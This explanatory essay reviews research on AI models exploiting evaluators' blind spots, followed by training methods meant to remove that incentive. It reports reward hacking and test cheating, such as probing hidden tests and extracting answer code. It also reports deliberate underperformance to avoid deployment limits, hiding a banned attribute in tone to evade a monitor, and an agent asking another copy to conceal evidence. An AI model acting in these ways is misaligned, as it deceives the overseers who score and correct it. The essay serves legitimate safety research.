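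The researchers tested four versions of o3, taken from different points in its training run, on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, whether the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users, those of OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the gap between the two parties changed comparatively little. Later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to authority in general.

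The choice between quotation marks or loops is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict over honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its task without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
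|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. The 87% figure was close to the late version's rate before it had read any of the documents, so the largest change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. The gap was similar when the task was to falsify a report.

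This is strong evidence that fixed habits alone don't explain the difference, since both copies came from the same model and differed only in the documents they had read. The late version had something like a belief about what its grader rewards, and that belief affected what it did. Such a belief is enough to make a system do what an evaluator mistakenly rewards, but the experiment didn't test whether the system would search for those mistakes.

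Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks with automatic marking. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that contained the tests. In the first, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 before the training. In the other, based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. This looks like the bottle cap in practice, because two models that cheat in the same way can differ greatly in how much they respond to beliefs about a grader. (The documents were about OpenAI's grader, though, and that may have meant less to Kimi.)

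The evidence that responsiveness grows over training comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to adjust the documents a great deal before the method worked, so if another model showed no gap, they couldn't be sure that it was indifferent to its grader. When they trained three models, each to please a known party, the method usually identified that party. The method did worst with the model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

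### Signs inside the model

A model may take a grader into account without writing about it. On tests designed to tempt o3, Højmark and colleagues found written reasoning about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model acted on what it presumed the grader wanted without writing about the grader.

They also cite Anthropic's system cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5's internal representations differed between tasks that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it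 earned less reward, which should not have happened if the behaviour were a habit that didn't use that representation.

The awareness may have had a fairly superficial effect. Digital Applied (2026), in a secondhand summary of the same card, reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating, with about 6% actively exploitative. By that account, the awareness affected how the model presented its work, for instance through hedging and showy transparency, but not the code itself. An owner who reads only the model's summary would still be judging mostly the presentation.

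Awareness of being tested is not always a sign of bad motives. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned possible tests significantly more often than earlier models, yet improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most measures of alignment. When Anthropic tried suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal sense of being tested, the company reported modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). Perhaps the model had been behaving better because it thought someone was watching. But the sense of being tested may also be part of how it recognises suspicious requests, in which case suppressing it would make the model worse at spotting misuse by real users.

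These studies detect whether a model is tracking its grader. They don't compare the model's beliefs about its work with what it reports, so they don't complete the £31 test.

### Cheating that begins with the checker

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its suite has over 100 coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that these take people between a few minutes and a day. METR considers a model to be cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

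The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. It was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. It was 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

How the model cheated is more relevant here than how often. On one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Investigating the checker before deciding what to submit goes beyond using a tone that people happen to trust. But training on thousands of automatically marked tasks could have taught the model a general routine of looking for the tests, and METR was studying its abilities, not its motives. In August 2026, METR reported that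 OpenAI agents involved in a security incident had also seemed interested in how their scorer worked.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told it of attempts by the model to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. (OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, but METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

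In Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, models rewarded for overt cheating during training misbehaved more on prompts unlike those in training, according to Højmark and colleagues. They think this happens because the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

A later study, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), supports the finding but doesn't settle what causes the spread. Misalignment rose at about the point where models began to cheat, and models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. Models trained with prompts that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour scored much like the models that never cheated. The researchers also tried to teach the same idea through invented documents, much like the ones about graders. The model then expressed the belief more often, even under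 adversarial prompting, but it still became misaligned when it learned to cheat. The prompt result might suggest that the harm comes from what a model takes cheating to mean, but the document result shows that changing what a model says about cheating is not enough to stop the spread. Neither result shows whether the misaligned models had an evaluator in mind.

Models that reason about graders do not always misbehave more widely. OpenAI ran some of the Anthropic study's tests on the versions of o3 described above and found no misaligned behaviour. This is compatible with the Anthropic study's result, because successful cheating was very rare in the OpenAI training run.

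### Programs and people as evaluators

The evaluator in most of this evidence was a program. METR's model was trying to get past hidden tests, and the grader in Højmark and colleagues' documents marked code automatically. In their experiments, the model had to choose between users and the grader, and the late version of o3 tended to favour the grader. If such a model harms a user, it may do so because a program failed to detect the harm, regardless of whether the user would have noticed it.

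People can also be graders, since companies train chatbots on their ratings. But Højmark and colleagues treat responsiveness to a grader as specific to a model and a kind of task. A model might reason about tests when it writes code but rely on simple habits of pleasing people when it chats. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI confirmed written reasoning about oversight or feedback in about 0.03% of the model's turns. Such explicit reasoning is therefore rare in ordinary use, though the count omits anything the model didn't write down.

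Wen and colleagues used human evaluators, but their results fit either explanation. A model that invents statistics may have learned that invented statistics tend to pass, or it may predict that this reader won't look them up. Researchers could help separate these explanations by telling the model that one reader checks every source but no arithmetic, and that another checks all the arithmetic but no sources. If the model's errors shifted to whatever each reader doesn't check, with no training in between, a habit learned in training would be a poor explanation.

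### Approval as a means

Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a model that aims for a high score as an end in itself from one that aims for it as a means to something else. A test in OpenAI's study comes closer, because it varied the consequences of a high score. Before answering a set of questions, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment or, in a second version, that scoring below the threshold would.

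Over o3's training, reasoning about being evaluated became significantly more common in the first version but not in the second. In the first version, the released model deliberately did badly in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% before its later training. OpenAI thought the model did this at least partly because of the consequences for its deployment or abilities. The behaviour persisted when researchers varied the set-up in many ways.

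In these samples o3 gave up marks, apparently to avoid what they would lead to, whereas a model that aimed only for high marks would have answered as well as it could. This is some evidence that a model can treat a score as a means to an end. But o3 did so in only about one sample in nine, and the test stated explicitly what was at stake. The result doesn't show whether o3 would work out such stakes for itself and win an owner's approval because of them.

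## Whether changes to training or labelling remove the incentive

The company may never find out whether its assistant represents the owner's blind spots, but it could still change the training so that exploiting them isn't rewarded. The most direct way would be to correct the reward. Wen and colleagues did this in their control, which was possible only because they had the right answers. Penalising tricks one at a time also requires somebody to notice each one. Other methods are meant for developers who expect to miss some mistakes.

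### Rewarding each step by itself

Some harmful plans need several steps. Suppose the £31 payment had carried the insurer's full name, so that the owner would have struck out a proposal to stop it. The assistant could rename the insurer "HBR Services" in his records one week and propose stopping the payment the next. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, where at least two of the steps are necessary for the high reward.

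Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits early actions with rewards that come later. Say the owner gives 4 points for the renaming, which looks like harmless tidying, and 5 for a useful reminder about a bill. The following week, the cancellation earns 31 points and the best honest saving earns 10. Training reinforces the renaming because renaming and then cancelling earns 35 points, compared with 15 for the reminder and the honest saving.

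MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) reinforces each step only for the points that step itself receives. The renaming then receives 4 points and the reminder 5, so training favours the reminder.

An assistant trained only on immediate reward would never prepare for anything. Asking three insurers for quotes, for example, saves no money until somebody acts on them. So the overseer also rewards each step for how useful he expects it to be later. The system maximises r_I + r_A at every step, where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is this forward-looking approval. The approval mustn't depend on what happens afterwards. The system can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer when he rates them.

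Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that such a system has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence how the overseer rates the current step.

In one test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash decided on invented applications for a $5,000 loan. It summarised each application, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the summary alone. Another copy of the model read the summaries and deducted points for any mention or hint of nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Someone who looked only at whether income exceeded expenses would be right 70% of the time.

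With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's penalties soon fell below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it made better decisions than anyone could without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In its summaries, it described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but wrote that an English teacher with the same figures had very little disposable income.

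To confirm this, the researchers changed the nationality on each application without changing the correct decision. The score of the model trained the ordinary way fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the final decision also reinforced the summary.

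The monitor contributed little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model with ordinary training still hid nationality in the tone. They think the model already tended not to mention it.

This is good evidence that MONA stops a particular kind of trick, but not that the trick is common. The loan task had only two steps, and the researchers deliberately included an incentive to use the trick. In another test, two models bid against each other in auctions. They never settled into the collusion that the researchers expected from ordinary training, so there was no such collusion for MONA to prevent.

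### When one step is enough

MONA doesn't help if the owner misjudges a single step, as when he gives the original £31 proposal a high rating straight away. The assistant did nothing earlier to set up the mistake and isn't waiting for a later reward, so cutting off later rewards changes nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't solve sycophancy, because one flattering reply is a single step. In their programming test, a model wrote its own tests and then a program to pass them. MONA stopped the model from writing tests that were too easy, but the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. They advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. This may not help with the Sunday list, because a name and an amount are about as small a step as the assistant could propose, and the owner still gets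 it wrong.

The protection also disappears if approval depends on results. The researchers tried rating each loan summary by whether a frozen copy of the model made the correct decision after reading it. The model being trained soon went back to hiding nationality in the tone, because this influenced the frozen copy too. Asking better-informed people to predict the results may fail in the same way. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a good score, and the overseer would then reward the summary without knowing that it hid nationality.

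Even when MONA works, it loses good plans that nobody understands along with the bad ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol with the help of a move that leading players first took for a blunder. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have marked it down. A system trained with MONA can still outperform an expert, because at each step it can find a better action than the expert would have taken. But because of the lost plans, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and suggested closer monitoring instead.

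They also warned against using the monitor as a training reward. They compared this to treating an infection with weak antibiotics, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

### Rating an action that the system didn't take

An earlier method deals with systems that can interfere with their own ratings. For example, an assistant can spend an evening either doing honest work or altering its owner's rating app so that every rating arrives 10 points higher. The owner rates honest work 1 and tampering 0, and the assistant currently chooses each option half of the time. If he rates whatever the assistant has just done, it receives 1 for honest work and 10 for tampering.

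*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action the assistant takes from the action the owner rates. The assistant takes one action, draws a second independently, and asks the owner to rate only the second. Training reinforces the rated action instead of the one taken. The owner's ratings of honest work are then recorded as 1 on evenings when the assistant works honestly and 11 on evenings when it tampers with the app, for an average of 6. His ratings of tampering are recorded as 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Honest work leads by 1 point, the same as it would if nobody had touched the app.

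The proof generalises this arithmetic. Because the system draws the two actions independently, tampering adds the same average amount to the rating of every option. The expected update depends only on differences between ratings, so the added amount cancels out.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where a character collected apples. The character received feedback through two blocks, and the distance between them represented the score. It could push or throw the blocks.

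| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, one step at a time | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action (decoupled) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Direct access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The character in the last row had no reason to tamper, so its 6% tampering rate is presumably accidental. Most of the improvement came from rewarding one step at a time, as MONA does. Decoupling then removed the remaining tampering above that 6%.

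The detector had caught every case of tampering by a character that hadn't trained against it. The character that did train against it learned to alternate between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results depend on two strong assumptions. The approval came from a program that knew how valuable each action was, so the overseer never misjudged one. The proof also assumes that tampering affects all ratings equally, but describing the £31 as an "unused legacy subscription" raises the rating of only that proposal. The owner would be misled just as badly if the assistant asked about the action without taking it. Uesato and colleagues call these "self-aggrandizing actions" and accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. Farquhar and colleagues later cited decoupled approval as related work that needed stronger assumptions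 than MONA, and their experiment with the frozen copy used a similar idea.

### Describing a better evaluator

Developers may know roughly how their raters go wrong even if they can't catch every mistake. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving the model this information by adding a description of the evaluator to each training example, such as "a hurried owner who doesn't look up company names". After training, the developers substitute a description of a better evaluator, perhaps one who reads every policy.

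The idea makes good use of the evaluation simulators that Friedl and colleagues warned about. If a system outputs what any evaluator described to it would believe, describing one who makes no mistakes should produce true answers.

In one experiment, a small model checked users' answers to one-digit sums. Half of the answers were wrong. The model earned 1 point for contradicting a wrong answer and s points for endorsing it, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The prompt stated s as a "suggestibility level" between 33% and 100%. The researchers then set the level to 0%, which had not appeared in training.

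Models trained without the level wrongly endorsed an answer 47.9% of the time, and models trained with randomly shuffled levels did so 47.6% of the time. With the correct levels, the figure was 21.6%, and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. (The first figure seems to be a share of all the sums. If so, the model was endorsing nearly every wrong answer.)

The method failed in three of the nine runs, where the model stayed as sycophantic as it was before training. In the other six, the model learned to follow the label.

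The experiment was also easier than the household case. Since s averaged 1, a model that wasn't given the level received as much reward on average for endorsing wrong answers as for contradicting them, so training gave it no incentive to change. A model that was given the level had many examples in which honesty received more reward, namely all those with a level below 67%, and only had to extend that pattern to zero. If every reviewer overlooks insurance, the training data contain no such pattern.

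The other experiment comes closer to that situation. Harris and colleagues trained a model on political writing that always favoured one side, with labels such as "strongly progressive" or "moderately conservative", and then asked for an unbiased evaluator. The model treated opposing requests even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels. The original model, before this training, did so 82.0% of the time, although it refused requests more often. The labels therefore offset a little under half of the decline. The grader was an AI model closely related to the one that wrote the training texts.

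Harris and colleagues discuss two ways the method could go wrong. A description of the feedback can be inaccurate, though they think it is easier to describe feedback correctly than to give perfect feedback. The model may also learn what its real evaluators are like and ignore a description of an evaluator who doesn't exist.

Errors that nobody knows about are a more serious gap. The owner can't write "I mistake my insurance for a subscription", because if he knew that, he wouldn't make the mistake. A general description such as "in a hurry" might cover it, but only if the model works out what hurried people miss. The training also teaches the model to adjust to its evaluator. In the arithmetic experiment, wrong endorsements increased as the stated level rose. An assistant trained this way could become worse for any user it judged easy to persuade.

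### Choosing from the better part of a trusted range

Developers can limit how hard the assistant searches for high-scoring actions instead of changing the goal it learns. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantiliser*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes as a compromise between imitating a person and maximising a score. The quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human bookkeeper might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. The designer chooses q, which might be a tenth.

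This puts a limit on expected harm. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantiliser drops everything outside the top fraction q and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

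expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D.

A quantiliser that samples from the top tenth of a trusted distribution, ranked by score, causes at most 10 times that distribution's expected harm. For the top hundredth, the limit is 100 times. These limits hold however badly the score misjudges the actions, because the proof does not depend on the score.

In the earlier example, about 5 bad plans passed along with 9,900 good ones and outranked them all. A random choice was bad once in 2,000 times, and the top choice was bad 99.4% of the time. A quantiliser that picks evenly from the top tenth chooses among about 990 plans and picks a bad one about once in 200 times. If it picks from the top hundredth, the rate is once in 20. Both rates are the highest the limit allows, because all the bad plans are in the part the quantiliser keeps.

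A quantiliser may give up little in savings. If the plans' savings are spread evenly between nothing and £60 a month, the top tenth save £57 on average. But if only one plan in 1,000 is worth having, a quantiliser that picks at random from the top tenth will choose it, on average, once in 100 choices.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes quantilisers as attractive because they let designers trust a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it. The paper compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. It leaves open how designers should estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept.

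Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the score's errors. It holds when the score mostly overrates actions. If the score can greatly underrate good actions, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee. For example, a human bookkeeper would sometimes renew the insurance, but renewal saves nothing, so a quantiliser that ranks actions by savings would place it near the bottom and drop it. The family would lose a benefit that was part of the trusted distribution.

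Carey also tried quantilisers on three simple games with a flawed score. In all three, they beat the agent that maximised the score. Compared with plain imitation of human players, one quantiliser did substantially better in one game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game, which wasn't the game where they did best.

Repeated choices weaken the protection. If a harmful scheme needs three unusual steps in successive weeks, and the bookkeeper would take each one once in 1,000 weeks, the chance that he would take all three is one in a billion. A quantiliser that uses the top tenth could make each step ten times as likely, and the whole scheme a thousand times as likely. Ranking complete three-week plans would again limit the increase to ten times, but the designer would need a trusted distribution of complete plans. *Reinforcement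 Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studied quantilisers and decoupled feedback, but left open whether combining them would give a stronger guarantee.

Best-of-n has a similar limit, since an action can be chosen only if it appears among the n drafts. The chance of that is at most n times the action's original probability, so using ten drafts can raise the expected harm at most tenfold. However, this limit is useful only if the drafts come from a trustworthy source. If RLHF has already made the model likely to propose cancelling insurance, the limit is too high to offer much protection. A comment on Forethought's newsletter says that training a quantiliser is an open problem.

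Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, limit the reward model's influence in another way. They assume that the total error in the rewards for a request is limited, and look for the mix of responses that would fall least short of the best possible choice under the worst error within that limit.

In Gans's example, the worst output had a slightly higher reward than the best (0.64 against 0.62). If the reward could be wrong by up to 0.1, Wang and colleagues' formula gives the worst output 60% of the time and the best 40%, which raises average acceptability to 0.6, from 0.4 under plain maximisation. In their experiments, the method peaked at 1.43 on a held-out measure of quality, compared with 1.27 for a widely used training method and 0.79 for one that guarded against the lowest possible reward.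 An error much larger than the assumed limit, such as the £300 by which the owner overrated one plan, could still largely determine the choice.

### Forbidding whatever nobody has approved

None of these methods stops the assistant from telling the insurer about a nonexistent burglar alarm if the owner never thought to forbid it. A *default-deny* rule does, because it treats every unlabelled action as bad until somebody approves it. Yudkowsky recommended something similar when he argued for a space of approved strategies.

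Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions and 200 of them are bad. The owner has time to review 100 chosen at random, and he misses a tenth of the bad ones among them. If the assistant may do anything he hasn't struck out, it has 982 actions to choose from, and 182 are bad. Under default-deny, where it may do only what he has approved, it has 82, and two are bad. But it has lost 720 of the 800 good actions.

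The owner reviewed and approved the two remaining bad actions, so default-deny removes unlabelled errors but not mislabelled ones. An assistant that ranks by savings may still put those two actions first. The rule may also cause more mislabelling, because an owner who has to approve 50 requests a week will probably read each one less carefully.

How well approval works depends largely on what counts as one action. If the owner approves "negotiate with the insurer", he may unknowingly approve the lie about the alarm. Requiring him to approve every sentence could prevent this, but then delegating the call would save him little effort.

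Farquhar and colleagues think such limits suit narrow jobs, such as managing the workload of a data centre, where designers can mark out a safe region and let the system act freely within it. They doubt this works for general-purpose systems, because the real world usually offers very many ways to do something.

A program could approve actions automatically if it could show that they were unlikely to cause harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves a limit on the chance of harm that could support such a rule. The program assigns a probability to each of many theories about how the world works and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. It multiplies each theory's current probability by the chance of harm that the theory predicts for the action. It then divides the largest result by δ times the probability it originally gave to the true theory. With probability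 at least 1 − δ, the real chance of harm never exceeds this figure.

The limit is very cautious. Suppose δ is 10% and the program originally gave the true theory a probability of 10%, so that it divides by their product, 0.01. The assistant wants to haggle over the phone bill, and one theory, with a probability of only 0.1%, predicts a 50% chance that the phone company will cut the family off for complaining. The limit on harm is then 0.0005/0.01, or 5%, so a rule that allowed at most 1% would forbid a harmless phone call. More evidence against that theory would lower the limit, but the program must have included the true theory from the start.

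### What each method assumes about the user

The methods make different assumptions about how people go wrong, and the original £31 payment, with its unfamiliar company name, brings this out.

| Method | Assumption about the user's errors | What happens to the £31 payment |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | He can judge single steps, though not what they lead to together | He approves the cancellation at once, and training reinforces it |
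| Decoupled approval | He judges accurately, and tampering shifts all his ratings equally | He misreads it in the same way when the assistant asks |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | Developers can describe his errors, and the model can imagine someone without them | The assistant may explain it, if it infers that a better evaluator would want to know |
| Quantiliser | Harmful actions that get past him are rare in the trusted distribution | The assistant seldom cancels it, if careful bookkeepers seldom would |
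| Default-deny | He overlooks bad actions but recognises those he sees | He has seen it and left it on the list, so the assistant may cancel it |

MONA and decoupled approval have the clearest theoretical guarantees about incentives, but neither would prevent the assistant from cancelling the insurance. They stop the assistant from causing the owner to make a mistake, and in this case he was already mistaken. The quantiliser would cancel the insurance less often, but cancelling would still rank near the top of its options. None of the five approaches ensures that the owner finds out what the payment buys, which is the aim of informed oversight.

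The methods have different gaps, so a developer could combine several, though their drawbacks would also add up. Default-deny could block the false claim about the alarm, MONA could remove the reward for renaming the insurer, and a quantiliser could limit how often the assistant picks actions the owner has misjudged.

### Removing the incentive or only moving it

A fall in one kind of bad behaviour doesn't show that the incentive has gone. In the loan test, the monitor found almost no mentions of nationality, but the model's decisions still depended on it. The tampering detector in the apple world changed how the character tampered without making it tamper less.

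A better test uses the two assistants with different blind spots, one whose reviewers never examine insurance and one whose reviewers never examine pension contributions. Under ordinary training, the copy with the insurance blind spot might make 12 harmful insurance proposals in every 100, and the other copy only two. The gap of ten measures how much the blind spot increases harmful proposals. Researchers could train both copies again with the new method and see whether the gap closes and stays closed as training continues. The people applying the method shouldn't know where the blind spots are, or they could fix those directly.

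Experts with plenty of time would also have to count every harmful proposal that the reviewers approved, including those unrelated to insurance or pensions. If harmful insurance proposals fell from 12 to two while misleading summaries of phone contracts rose from three to 13, the method would only have moved the problem. The planted blind spots should include both single misjudged steps and schemes that take several weeks, since MONA might work well against the schemes but have no effect on the single steps.

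Finally, a method can appear to remove the incentive by making the assistant less capable. An assistant that proposes nothing passes every test of this kind. The fair comparison is with an ordinary assistant whose training stopped earlier, once it saved families the same amount of money. If both save £20 a month and get the same number of harmful proposals approved, the new method is no better than stopping early. Wang and colleagues came closest to this comparison, because they compared the methods at their peaks, before further training made the results worse. But they measured quality with another reward score rather than the judgement of well-informed people.
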